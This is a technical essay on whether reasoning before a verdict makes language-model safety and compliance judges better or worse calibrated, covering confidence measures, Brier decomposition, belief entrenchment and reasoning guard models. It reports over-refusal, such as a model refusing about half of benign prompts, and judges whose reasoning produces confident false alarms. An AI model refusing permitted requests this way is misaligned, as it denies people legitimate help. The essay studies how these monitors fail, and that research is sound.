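# How reasoning before the verdict affects the calibration of language-model judges

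## Judges that reason, and what calibrated confidence means

A language-model judge is a language model that decides whether a text, an answer or an action meets a stated standard. Companies use such judges to screen what people type into chatbots, to check what the chatbots reply, and to grade the output of other models. A yes-or-no decision about whether something follows a rule is a compliance verdict. The judge can state it at once (a direct verdict) or write some reasoning first (a reasoning trace). In both cases the operator can attach a confidence score to the verdict. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) points out that an operator with trustworthy confidence scores can leave the clear cases to a cheap model and keep expensive judges or human reviewers for the doubtful ones. Reasoning might make the score a better guide to the judge's errors, or it might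 make wrong verdicts look certain. Whether reasoning makes the judge more accurate does not determine which of these happens.

In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) asked a small open model, Llama-3-8B, to reason about whether a chatbot request was safe and then classify it. The request, "script a 60 second youtube video about making money with AI tools", is labelled safe in ToxicChat, a set of user messages with safety labels. The researchers cut off the reasoning trace after each token (a word or piece of a word) and measured the probability of the verdict "unsafe" at that point. The probability was 9% before the reasoning began. It fell to about zero while the trace described a creative and possibly educational project, jumped at the word "However", fluctuated for a sentence or two, and settled near 99% once the trace brought up scams and get-rich-quick schemes,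 which the user had not mentioned.

Before reasoning, the judge correctly passes the request with 91% confidence. After reasoning, it wrongly fails the request with 99% confidence. The 91% is only a close approximation of the confidence in a direct verdict, because the prompt still asked for reasoning. Chegini and colleagues chose this case to illustrate a false alarm. Reasoning also removed many false alarms in the same experiments, so the example doesn't show how often reasoning causes them.

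The rule in this example leaves the model to decide what "unsafe" means. An earlier version of the paper (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller rule for a different task, checking an answer against a source document. The answer fails if it contradicts the source or adds information beyond it. It passes if the source supports everything in it, even if the answer is incomplete or partly irrelevant. A judge applying this rule has specific criteria and a text to check the answer against, which is closer to what most people would understand as rule compliance.

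### Where the reasoning comes from

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on everything before it. Reasoning can therefore influence a verdict only if it comes first.

With an ordinary model, the experimenter has to ask for reasoning. Chegini and colleagues ask for "your reasoning first, then your classification", and for the direct verdict they ask for the classification alone. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, likewise have the judge explain itself briefly before its judgment. Such traces tend to be short; the one about the YouTube video is a few sentences long.

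A reasoning model, by contrast, writes a long trace by default because its developers trained it to, so an experimenter who wants a direct verdict has to suppress the trace. Chegini and colleagues did this with three open models (QwQ-32B, K2-Think and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1) by inserting an empty pair of thinking tags at the start of the output, so that the model continued as if it had already finished reasoning. Commercial models may have a setting for this. OpenAI's API reference lists levels of reasoning effort from "none" to "max", though not every model supports every level. Telling the model not to reason is less reliable. *When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* (2026), an anonymous conference submission covering 18 models, reports that five of the seven reasoning models in its suppression experiment could not suppress their traces.

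Some studies instead compare a reasoning model with a different, ordinary model from the same developer. This is a weaker test because the two may also differ in size and training. The same submission compares QwQ, which has 32 billion parameters, with a Qwen 2.5 model that has 72 billion. It treats its Qwen3 pair, which shares one base model, as the best controlled of its five comparisons.

An explanation written after the verdict cannot change the verdict or the probability the model gave it. The order of two fields in a template can therefore determine whether the reasoning affects the verdict. If "classification" comes above "reasoning", the model gives a direct verdict and then justifies it. A reasoning model, however, may write a hidden trace before the verdict and a visible explanation after it, in which case only the hidden trace can affect the verdict. If the model states its confidence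 at the very end, the explanation can still affect that number.

Reasoning that comes before a verdict does not necessarily influence it. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) warns that reasoning about safety can be a "rubber stamp" for a response the model would have given anyway. *When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* used a second language model to classify 2,844 reasoning traces. It labelled 61% deliberative (the trace treats the decision as open and works through the tension), 18% assessment-only (it evaluates the request but treats the answer as obvious) and 21% minimal. The boundary between deliberation and assessment is not sharp, and the model annotators agreed only moderately about it.

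### Three sources of confidence

**Token confidence** is the probability the model assigns to the word that states its verdict. At each step the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the logits into probabilities. Chegini and colleagues append the opening of the answer, up to the point where "Safe" or "Unsafe" must follow, and read off those two. For a direct verdict the opening goes straight after the prompt; for a reasoned verdict it goes after the finished trace. Writing $z_U$ and $z_S$ for the two logits, the normalised score is

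$$p = \frac{e^{z_U}}{e^{z_U} + e^{z_S}}$$

This $p$ is a violation score. Confidence in the verdict is the larger of $p$ and $1-p$, so 9% "unsafe" means 91% confidence in "safe". Most users of judges discard the score and keep the most likely word. Wang and colleagues describe this as taking the mode of the judge's distribution, and compare it with taking the mean, which is $p$ for a yes-or-no verdict coded as 1 and 0.

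When a judge reasons before giving its verdict, the probability it assigns to the verdict token is conditional on the reasoning trace. That probability measures how strongly this trace supports the verdict, and a second trace from the same model on the same case might lead to the opposite verdict.

Reading it also requires access to the model's probabilities. Anyone can get them from an open model, but a commercial provider can withhold them. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user reports that a request to a GPT-5 series model returned the error "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", although one developer got some probabilities from GPT-5.1. A participant in another thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, traces the restriction to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. These are users' reports, and the details vary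 between models. Radharapu and colleagues also argue that correction methods that work on a single output token do not apply to judges that write many tokens of reasoning. The procedure of Chegini and colleagues avoids this problem by reducing the reasoned judgment to one last token, but it works only if the model will continue from text that the experimenter supplies.

**Stated confidence** is the number or phrase a model gives to report how sure it is. Chegini and colleagues ask for a number from 0 to 100, where 0 means no confidence that the classification is correct and 100 means absolute certainty. Because this method needs only text output, it works with almost any model, though probably not with a judge whose training has left it able to produce only a label. But the number is itself generated text and has no built-in connection to the probability of the verdict. The scale is also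 slightly awkward when there are only two possible verdicts. One sample answer in the prompt is "Unsafe" with a confidence of 15, which, taken literally, means the judge should have chosen the other verdict.

**Vote share** is the fraction of a judge's repeated runs that end in the same verdict. The runs can differ because tokens are chosen with some randomness, set by the "temperature". If eight out of ten runs return "violation", the confidence is 80%. For direct verdicts at the standard temperature of 1, vote share only estimates token confidence, and takes more computation to do so. For reasoned verdicts, it also reflects disagreement among the reasoning traces, because each run produces its own.

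The obvious drawback is the extra computation. Radharapu and colleagues tried between 5 and 30 runs and got their best results from ten, at a temperature of 0.7, which takes roughly ten times the computation of a single verdict. Ten runs also allow only a few distinct values for the vote share. At temperature zero the runs are practically identical, so the vote share is uninformative. According to a developer's table in the forum thread *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, OpenAI's reasoning models generally accept no sampling settings. Users can still repeat the request, but they cannot choose how much the runs vary.

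### Measuring calibration

Calibration is agreement between confidence and frequency. A judge is calibrated if, for every level of confidence $p$, a fraction $p$ of the verdicts it gives at that level are right:

$$P(\text{verdict correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

Overconfidence means that average confidence is higher than the share of correct verdicts. No finite sample is large enough to check the equation at every $p$, as *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) notes in a study of models that screen text for safety. Researchers therefore group verdicts into bins of similar confidence and compute the expected calibration error (ECE):

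$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $N$ is the number of verdicts, $B_m$ is the set of verdicts in bin $m$, acc is the share of them that are right and conf is their average confidence. Suppose a judge gives 100 verdicts, all at 95% confidence, and 80 are right. They fall into one bin, with a gap of $|0.80 - 0.95| = 0.15$, so the ECE is 0.15, or 15 points. The absolute value removes the direction of the error, and one has to look at the bins to see that this is overconfidence. The result also depends on how wide the bins are. For that reason Radharapu and colleagues rely mainly on the Kuiper statistic, which needs no bins. They sort the verdicts by confidence $S_j$, set $R_j$ to 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and form running sums, starting from $C_0 = 0$:

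$$C_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k}(R_j - S_j)\,W_j, \qquad \text{Kuiper} = \max_k C_k - \min_k C_k$$

With the weights $W_j$ equal to $S_j$, errors at high confidence count for more.

The Brier score is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome, and again lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat{y}_i - y_i)^2$$

with $\hat{y}_i$ for the confidence and $y_i$ for the outcome, 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong. In the example, each of the 80 right verdicts costs $0.05^2$ and each of the 20 wrong ones costs $0.95^2$, for an average of 0.1825. Had the judge claimed 80% throughout, the average would have been 0.16. The excess of 0.0225 is the square of the 15-point gap. Accuracy gives a judge no reason to be modest, since any belief above 50% leads to the same verdict, whereas the expected Brier score is lowest when the judge reports the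 true probability. Wang and colleagues use squared error as a measure of calibration on these grounds, though the score can be split into parts and only one of them is calibration.

### Measuring discrimination

A confidence score can also rank cases. Discrimination is how well the score ranks violations above compliant cases, or right verdicts above wrong ones. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). The curve plots recall, the share of violations caught, against the false-alarm rate, the share of compliant texts flagged, as the threshold for flagging a text moves from the top of the scale to the bottom. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen compliant text, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 for a score that ranks no better than chance and 1 for a perfect score.

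Only the order of the scores matters for AUROC, so it can come apart from calibration completely. Here are three invented judges, each with 80 right verdicts out of 100:

| Confidence the judge reports | ECE | Brier score | AUROC, right against wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% on every verdict | 0.15 | 0.183 | 0.5 |
| 80% on every verdict | 0 | 0.160 | 0.5 |
| 99% when right, 85% when wrong | 0.178 | 0.145 | 1.0 |

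The judge that always reports 80% is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help find the 20 errors. The judge in the last row has the worst calibration of the three, but sending every verdict below 90% to a human would catch all its mistakes. It also has the best Brier score, which measures both calibration and how well confidence separates correct verdicts from wrong ones.

Published AUROC figures need some care because there are two versions. Chegini and colleagues measure how well scores separate violations from safe texts, while studies of stated confidence more often measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The same judge can do well on one and badly on the other. The Brier score avoids this problem for yes-or-no verdicts because scoring $p$ against the true label gives the same number as scoring confidence against correctness.

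AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use. A filter that wrongly blocks 10% of harmless requests is intolerable in a product with millions of users, so Chegini and colleagues report recall at a fixed false-alarm rate, usually 1%. Suppose there are 1,000 compliant texts and 100 violations. A 1% false-alarm rate allows at most 10 false alarms. If 80 of the violations and 30 of the compliant texts all score exactly 0.99, and nothing scores higher, a threshold of 0.99 or lower gives at least 30 false alarms and a higher one catches nothing, so recall at 1% is zero. The AUROC is still about 0.885 if the remaining scores are in random order.

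Pile-ups like this are one reason to watch for polarization, the concentration of scores near 0 and 1. Chegini and colleagues found that a safety judge's scores after reasoning lay mostly below 0.1 or above 0.9, while more of its direct scores fell between 0.3 and 0.7. Polarized scores can still be well calibrated, for example if 99% of the verdicts given at 99% confidence are right. Polarization becomes a problem when scores move toward the extremes faster than errors decrease.

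A judge's accuracy doesn't show whether it is well calibrated. Radharapu and colleagues found similar calibration in judges with and without special training for the task, although their accuracy differed. An easy test set can also make a judge look better calibrated than it is, since a judge that always reports 95% confidence will look calibrated on any set where it is right 95% of the time.

### The other meaning of "calibration"

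Part of the safety literature uses the word for something else, the balance between refusing harmful requests and accepting harmless ones. *VSCBench* (2025), a test set of 3,600 image-and-text pairs, introduces "safety calibration" to cover both a model that answers hazardous queries and a model that refuses safe ones. *RISA* (2026) writes of "refusal calibration" in the same sense. *When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* gives it a formula:

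$$\text{Cal} = R_{\text{harm}} - R_{\text{over}}$$

where $R_{\text{harm}}$ is the refusal rate on harmful prompts and $R_{\text{over}}$ the refusal rate on benign ones. OpenAI's o4-mini refused 96% of the harmful prompts and 49% of the benign ones, for a Cal of 0.47. A footnote in the submission separates this from calibration in the sense of probabilities.

In the terms used above, Cal is recall minus the false-alarm rate at a single threshold, so it measures the quality of verdicts and doesn't use the judge's confidence. A judge that got every case right while reporting 60% confidence each time would score a perfect 1 on Cal and have an ECE of 0.40. When a paper of this kind concludes that reasoning improves or harms "calibration", the finding describes which requests the model refuses and doesn't show whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy.

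## Theory: what reasoning should do to confidence

A judge that reasons first makes two random choices: which trace to write, and which verdict to give after it. Let $x$ be the case (the rule and the text under review), $z$ the trace, and $V$ the verdict, with $V=1$ for "violation" and $V=0$ for "compliant". The probability that the judge reports a violation is the average, over all the traces it might write, of the probability of that verdict after each one:

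$$P(V=1\mid x)=\sum_z P(z\mid x)\,P(V=1\mid x,z)$$

The average over traces weights each trace by how likely the judge is to write it. A single run gives only $P(V=1\mid x,z)$ for one trace, which may be far from that average. For this reason, *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) treats the uncertainty over answers after combining the traces as the relevant one.

### From within one trace to between traces

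Write $p_z$ for the violation score after trace $z$ and $\bar p$ for its average over traces. A yes-or-no outcome with probability $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, which is zero at certainty and largest at 0.5. The law of total variance splits the judge's overall uncertainty about its verdict into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\bar p(1-\bar p)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_z\bigl[p_z(1-p_z)\bigr]}_{\text{within a trace}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_z(p_z)}_{\text{between traces}}$$

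Suppose that on some case 60% of a judge's traces end with a violation score of 0.98 and 40% end at 0.03. The average score is 0.60 and the total variance is 0.24, of which 0.023 is within traces and 0.217, about 90%, is between them. Each run gives at least 97% confidence in its verdict, yet two runs on the same case reach opposite verdicts 48% of the time. A direct judge with a score of 0.60 has the same total variance, but all of it is reflected in that single score. Wang and colleagues call the narrowing of a judge's scores after reasoning "sharpening" and attribute it to the judge losing its initial spread as it commits to one trace.

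Other papers use the same split and name its parts. *ALARM* (2025), which describes an anomaly detector built on a language model, attributes the between-trace part to the reasoning and the rest to the model's inherent randomness. *ODAR* (2026) applies the split to surprisal (how improbable the model finds its own output) and calls the between-trace part "epistemic" (uncertainty from ignorance). It also assumes that this part dominates in rigorous reasoning tasks. Neither the label nor the assumption follows from the arithmetic. Traces can disagree because the case is hard and the judge doesn't know the answer, or because the reasoning strayed at random on a case that the judge would have got right without it.

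### Why the direct score need not equal the average

The averaging identity holds within the reasoned mode, so the average over traces need not equal the score the same model would give directly. A model asked for an immediate verdict computes a probability from a different prompt, without summing over all its possible traces. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, state that the two probabilities differ, and *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (2025) gives them separate symbols. Training that rewards a correct answer after reasoning doesn't specifically push the direct probability to match the average.

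An operator would not want the direct score and the average score after reasoning to match on every case. For example, a rule may limit answers to 100 words. A direct judge may estimate an answer's length only roughly and give a violation score of 0.60. If it first counts the words correctly, nearly every trace will end in the same verdict, so the average over traces will be close to 0 or 1. The count is useful because it moves the score away from 0.60. An operator could reasonably ask instead that the scores after reasoning average 0.60 over many answers that started at 0.60.

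### The same polarized scores can be very good or very bad

Suppose that 60% of the cases to which a direct judge gives a violation score of 0.60 are violations. The judge is calibrated on these cases, and its Brier score is $0.6\times0.4^2+0.4\times0.6^2=0.24$. Now suppose the judge reasons once about each case and, as before, 60% of the traces end at a score of 0.98 and 40% at 0.03.

If the traces track the truth at those rates, 98% of the cases scored 0.98 and 3% of those scored 0.03 are violations, and the Brier score falls to 0.023. If the traces carry no information about the truth, 60% of the cases in each group are violations, and the Brier score rises to 0.457. A histogram of the judge's scores would be the same in both situations.

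A standard decomposition of the Brier score shows where the difference comes from. Group the cases by score, and let $w_k$ be the share of cases in group $k$, $s_k$ their score, $o_k$ the share of them that are violations, and $\bar o$ the share of violations overall:

$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{\sum_k w_k(s_k-o_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}}-\underbrace{\sum_k w_k(o_k-\bar o)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\bar o(1-\bar o)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

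Reliability measures calibration error, so a lower value is better despite the name. Resolution measures how well the scores separate cases into groups with different violation rates, so a higher value is better. Uncertainty depends only on the cases.

| Judge | Violations among cases at 0.98 | Violations among cases at 0.03 | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | Correct verdicts |
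|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, 0.60 on every case | n/a | n/a | 0 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.240 | 60% |
| Traces track the truth | 98% | 3% | 0 | 0.217 | 0.240 | 0.023 | 98% |
| Traces are partly informative | 79% | 31.5% | 0.054 | 0.054 | 0.240 | 0.240 | 75% |
| Traces carry no information | 60% | 60% | 0.217 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.457 | 52% |

The 0.217 is the between-trace variance from above. It counts as resolution and lowers the Brier score by that amount when the traces are informative, but it counts as miscalibration and raises the score by the same amount when they are uninformative.

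The partly informative judge is probably more realistic. Its reasoning raises the share of correct verdicts from 60% to 75%, but its average confidence is now 98% and its Brier score is no better than before, which is the break-even point. When the average score stays the same, reasoning improves the Brier score only if the true gap in violation rates between the two groups is more than half the gap in their scores. Here the scores are 95 points apart, so the violation rates have to be more than 47.5 points apart.

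Polarization alone therefore doesn't show overconfidence. To tell the cases in the table apart one needs to know which verdicts were right.

Some cases also limit what reasoning can achieve. The example assumes that each case has a right answer that the direct judge doesn't know, but a score of 0.60 could also mean that 60% of competent reviewers would call the text a violation. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) separates this disagreement among experts, which further labelling cannot remove, from the judge's ignorance of how the experts would divide. If all the uncertainty comes from expert disagreement, no trace can predict the next expert's label, and the best achievable expected Brier score is 0.24. Reasoning that moves the judge's score to 0.98 then makes its expected Brier score worse. The paper tested the separation by having a language model judge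 dice whose bias and expected disagreement were known exactly, and found that the model's stated confidence did not predict its actual error.

### What a coherent reasoner can predict about itself

Probability theory does place one constraint on how scores may move. A Bayesian reasoner, meaning one whose beliefs follow the laws of probability, cannot predict which way its belief will move. If it expected to believe 0.80 after thinking about a case, it should already believe 0.80. Formally, for every starting value $p$,

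$$\mathbb{E}[\,p_{\text{after}}-p_{\text{before}}\mid p_{\text{before}}=p\,]=0$$

Mathematicians call this the martingale property. It doesn't quite fit a reasoning judge, because a reasoning trace adds no new facts about the text, and an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power would gain nothing from it. But the result of a real judge's reasoning isn't available to it in advance, and the expectation is an average over many cases that started at the same score.

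The constraint applies to the violation score. A coherent reasoner should still expect its confidence in the verdict to rise. In the example, the average violation score stays at 0.60 while average confidence rises from 60% to 98%. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between the probability, estimated before reasoning, that a model will answer a question correctly and the probability that the answer it reached is correct. Before reasoning, a judge whose reasoning reliably leads to the right verdict could reasonably put only 0.60 on "violation" and still be 98% sure that its eventual verdict will be right. Finlay and colleagues trained models to give both estimates. They scored the early estimate against the share of correct answers over several attempts at the same question, and the late one against whether that particular attempt was correct. On a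 set of maths problems, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way had an ECE 52.5% lower than the best version trained to give only one estimate.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested whether language models meet the coherence condition. They regressed the change in belief on the starting belief:

$$\Delta b=\beta_1\, b_{\text{prior}}+\beta_0+\varepsilon$$

The Martingale Score is the estimate of $\beta_1$, and it is zero for a coherent reasoner. A positive score means that high beliefs tend to go higher and low ones lower, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. They tested six models on forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decisions on whether a machine-learning conference should accept a paper. The acceptance decisions are the closest to a compliance verdict, since the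 model decides whether a submission meets the conference's standard.

When models reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, question type and system prompt. All three exceptions were paper decisions under a prompt that told the model to argue only for its existing view. The average score was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. With a score of 0.1, a belief that starts at 0.9 moves up by 8 percentage points more per reasoning step than one that starts at 0.1, and this difference can accumulate over several steps. DeepSeek R1, the only reasoning model of the six, was clearly the least entrenched.

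These results are suggestive, but they measure something a little different from a judge's confidence. He and colleagues had GPT-4o read each trace as an outside observer and rate how probable the answer seemed after each step, rather than using token probabilities. Its ratings correlated at about 0.75 with those of other models and at 0.72 and 0.88 with those of two people who rated about 20 problems each. But GPT-4o could see later steps when it rated earlier ones. If those steps influenced its starting value, that alone would push the score up.

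A more basic problem is that a positive score need not mean overconfidence. Suppose an underconfident direct judge gives 0.60 to cases of which 80% are violations and 0.40 to cases of which 20% are. If reasoning makes it perfectly calibrated, its average scores will move to 0.80 and 0.20, and its Martingale Score will be 2, far above anything He and colleagues measured. The score detects a real incoherence, but the error is in the starting belief. The test can also miss faults. The judge in the table whose traces carry no information passes because its scores still average 0.60. A judge whose reasoning adds the same 10 points to every violation score also passes, since the regression puts a uniform shift into $\beta_0$. Missing such a shift matters for compliance, where a judge told to look for breaches might well find more of them the longer it looks.

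He and colleagues offer evidence that entrenchment correlates with worse forecasts across their forecasting set-ups. A forecaster who always answers 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25. A Martingale Score of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly below that, and a Martingale Score of 0.04 to one above it. The researchers concede that they could not show the same correlation for paper decisions, and suggest that acceptance decisions are too noisy to serve as a standard of truth.

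*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) looked for violations of the same martingale property in sequences of answers generated by a model. The distribution of answers drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. The paper notes that settling is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't prove it. The result concerns successive answers rather than steps within one reasoning trace, so it is only loosely relevant to a judge that reasons once.

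### The lock-in argument

*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) makes the most explicit argument that reasoning should cause overconfidence. Its "hypothesis lock-in" model has three premises.

1. **An early guess.** The model settles on a hypothesis at the start of the trace. It doesn't have to announce one, because its first few words can play that role.
2. **Later text that favours the guess.** As the trace grows, text that agrees with the guess becomes more likely and text that contradicts it becomes less likely.
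3. **Confidence read from internal consistency.** The more of the trace agrees with the guess, the higher the confidence the model reports at the end.

Since the judge makes its guess at the start and hardly ever changes it, extra reasoning raises confidence without improving accuracy. If the early guess is right 80% of the time and confidence starts at 60%, some reasoning will improve calibration by raising confidence towards 80%. Reasoning that pushes confidence above 80% makes the judge overconfident.

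The conclusion follows, but it depends heavily on its premises. Hiremath and Hiremath assume that agreement with the guess never declines along the trace, on the grounds that the guess stays in the model's context and training rewards coherent text. They also assume the link from consistency to confidence, which ignores the trace's content. A trace that checks a text against each clause of a rule could be as consistent as one that repeats "this looks like a violation".

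Some of the support comes from models that answer questions about images. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) tracked a model's confidence in its final answer as it reasoned about a measurement. The right answer was 2 inches, but the model said 3 with or without reasoning. When it reasoned, its confidence in the wrong answer rose as the trace converged on it and ended higher than when it answered directly. Across four sets of image tasks, reasoning usually improved accuracy but made token probabilities worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Welch and colleagues attribute this to "implicit answer conditioning", meaning that once the trace has reached a conclusion, the probability of the answer mostly measures whether it matches the trace.

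### Reversals, and what each account predicts

Models sometimes revise their early answers, which is an obvious objection to lock-in. Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge this. They describe their propositions as stylized and say that revision partly explains why accuracy rose with heavy reasoning in their own small experiment. In the trace about the YouTube video, the violation score also went from near zero to near 99%, so the error there did not come from the judge sticking to an early guess.

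Implicit answer conditioning doesn't depend on the early guess, so this objection doesn't apply to it. Even if the judge switches conclusions several times, the last conclusion in the trace will still make the matching verdict almost certain. An operator would then see high token confidence whether the reasoning was good or bad.

The lock-in model also leaves open how the judge picks its guess, and the answer changes what an operator would observe. Hiremath and Hiremath define the guess as a random draw. A judge that starts at 0.60 would then guess "violation" in 60% of runs and "compliant" in the rest, and become nearly certain either way. That reproduces the uninformative traces of the worked example. But they also expect wrong answers to recur across repeated runs, which follows only if the draw nearly always lands on the same guess. If the judge always starts from the verdict it favours,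 every case that begins at 0.60 ends at 0.98. Here is what each possibility implies for those cases:

| Account | Reversals within a trace | Average violation score afterwards | Repeated runs on one case | Accuracy with more reasoning | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning works out the case | happen, mostly towards the truth | 0.60 | mostly agree and are right | rises | 0.023 |
| Lock-in on a random guess | rare | 0.60 | split about 60 to 40 | stays flat | 0.457 |
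| Lock-in on the favoured guess | rare | 0.98 | agree, right or wrong | stays flat | 0.384 |

The column on repeated runs matters most in practice. If the judge's guess is random, the share of votes for each verdict shows the uncertainty that a single run doesn't show. But repeating the run adds no information if the judge always commits to the verdict it favours, because every run then gives the same result.

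The evidence is mixed. Welch and colleagues found that agreement over ten runs was still a reliable guide to errors after reasoning, and often a better one than before. This fits either useful reasoning or random guesses. The entrenchment that He and colleagues report, in which beliefs move away from the middle, fits the favoured guess better.

Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Fail*, suggest that the pattern depends on the model and the task. They measured a model's uncertainty about each token of its trace and tried to predict wrong answers from the first 128 to 2,048 tokens. In "committed failure", uncertainty early in the trace predicts errors better than uncertainty across the whole trace, which is consistent with the model settling on a wrong path early. In "persistent uncertainty", the whole trace predicts errors best. Their framework's predictions held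 in 20 of 23 model and test-set pairings. They argue that a committed model can repeat the same wrong answer in every run, so that measuring confidence by vote share gives that answer high confidence.

Their test sets covered maths, science and programming. They also tried 230 questions from the American law-school admission test, which are closer to applying stated rules, but every model they tested on those questions fell outside the conditions under which the method works. It is therefore still unclear which pattern a compliance judge would follow.

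## Compliance studies that record only verdicts

Many studies of safety and compliance judges count right and wrong verdicts without recording how confident the judge was. They show how reasoning changes the number and kind of mistakes, but they can't show whether it makes the judge's confidence more trustworthy.

### Why developers built judges that reason

Three publications favour safety judges that reason before giving a verdict, for reasons unrelated to the confidence score. Developers trained early safety judges, such as Meta's LLaMA Guard, to output a label based on a fixed list of harms. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) object in *GuardReasoner* that such judges are less accurate than they could be, don't explain their labels and struggle with harms that aren't on the list. *RSafe* (2025) argues that reasoning should help with new kinds of harm and with prompts written to fool the judge.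 OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends a reasoning judge for nuanced subjects, for developers with few labelled examples, and for cases where an explainable label matters more than a fast one.

Liu and colleagues trained their judge, GuardReasoner, in two stages. First, they gave GPT-4o a user's prompt, a chatbot's reply and the correct labels, and had it write reasoning steps that led to those labels. They used the resulting examples, about 127,000 in total, to train Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to write the reasoning and then the verdict. Second, they ran the trained model several times on each example, kept those where some runs were right and others wrong, and trained it to prefer the right outputs.

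Both stages could affect the judge's confidence. GPT-4o had the answer whenever it wrote a trace, so the traces may include few examples of justified doubt. The second stage trains the judge on the cases where repeated runs disagree. If it mostly makes the judge more consistent rather than more accurate on those cases, the vote share will become a poorer guide to errors.

The evaluation covers 13 test sets and three tasks: spotting harmful requests, spotting harmful replies and recognising refusals. The main score is F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of flagged cases that really are violations) with recall $R$:

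$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The 8-billion-parameter GuardReasoner averaged 84.1%, against 78.6% for GPT-4o when prompted to reason and 63.3% for LLaMA Guard 3. Comparing it with the same Llama models trained on labels alone is more informative. The first stage of reasoning training added between 6 and 9 points for the two smaller models. For the largest, it added 4 points over the version trained on labels from one of the four source datasets and 16 over the version trained on labels from all four. Reasoning raised the average output from 17 tokens per case to 260.

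Some of GuardReasoner's remaining errors were mistakes in the test labels. Three annotators reviewed cases where GuardReasoner disagreed with the benchmark, and after their corrections GuardReasoner's F1 on harmful requests rose from 81.1% to 89.9%. The annotators could see GuardReasoner's explanations, which may have swayed them. Still, wrong labels are a problem for any study of calibration, because a judge that is confident and correct will look overconfident if the label is wrong.

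On two test sets, Liu and colleagues also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which requires a score for each case. Like AUROC, it measures ranking and not calibration. They use it to compare GuardReasoner with a different judge, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Chegini and colleagues later ran a stricter ranking test on a model trained with GuardReasoner's data, measuring recall at a 1% false-alarm rate.

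### Judges that apply a policy supplied by the user

A company's own rules often have little to do with harm. In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) give the example of Air Canada, which had to honour refunds that its chatbot had offered by mistake. In their test, DynaBench, a judge reads a policy and a conversation and decides whether the chatbot broke any of the rules. Typical rules are "Do not give discounts" and "Only authorize returns for orders placed in the last 60 days". DynaBench therefore measures rule compliance much more directly than a general test of harmfulness does. The test set has 543 conversations, and the median policy contains ten rules.

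Their own judge, DynaGuard, learned from a mixture of examples with and without reasoning. The operator chooses the mode by starting the model's output with either a thinking tag or an answer tag. Hoover and colleagues also ran GuardReasoner both ways. These are the F1 scores of the 8-billion-parameter versions:

| Judge | Mode | Average of six safety test sets | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner | direct verdict | 75.1% | 51.1% |
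| GuardReasoner | reasoning first | 81.5% | 22.0% |
| DynaGuard | direct verdict | 79.6% | 72.5% |
| DynaGuard | reasoning first | 81.1% | 73.1% |

Reasoning helped GuardReasoner on the kind of task it was trained for and hurt it badly on unfamiliar rules. One likely explanation is that its reasoning traces focus on harm, and a violation such as an unauthorised discount isn't harmful. If so, most of its errors would be missed violations. F1 alone can't confirm this, but its score of 22% suggests that it flagged too few conversations, since a judge that flagged everything would score 67% on a test where half the conversations contained violations.

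The choice of mode made little difference to DynaGuard's performance on DynaBench. In a separate experiment, a 4-billion-parameter model reached an F1 of 75.9% on DynaBench when trained on labels alone and 75.4% when trained with reasoning followed by reinforcement learning. The second method did better by 15 points on WildGuard, a conventional safety test. A judge that can already apply written policies may therefore gain little accuracy from reasoning about them. An operator who wants an explanation also doesn't need the reasoning to come first, because DynaGuard can explain its verdict afterwards.

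OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models rely even more on the written policy, since they reason from whatever policy the operator supplies and label content under it. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the hardest test gives the judge several policies at once and counts a case as correct only if every label is right. The larger model got 46.3% of cases right and the smaller one 43.6%. The general-purpose models they were built from scored about 32%, and an internal OpenAI judge scored 52.2%. Accuracy on individual labels is higher, because a single wrong label fails the whole case. If there were five policies per case and errors were independent, 46.3% would mean that about 86% of labels were right. On two public moderation sets, both models had F1 scores of about 80% or a little higher.

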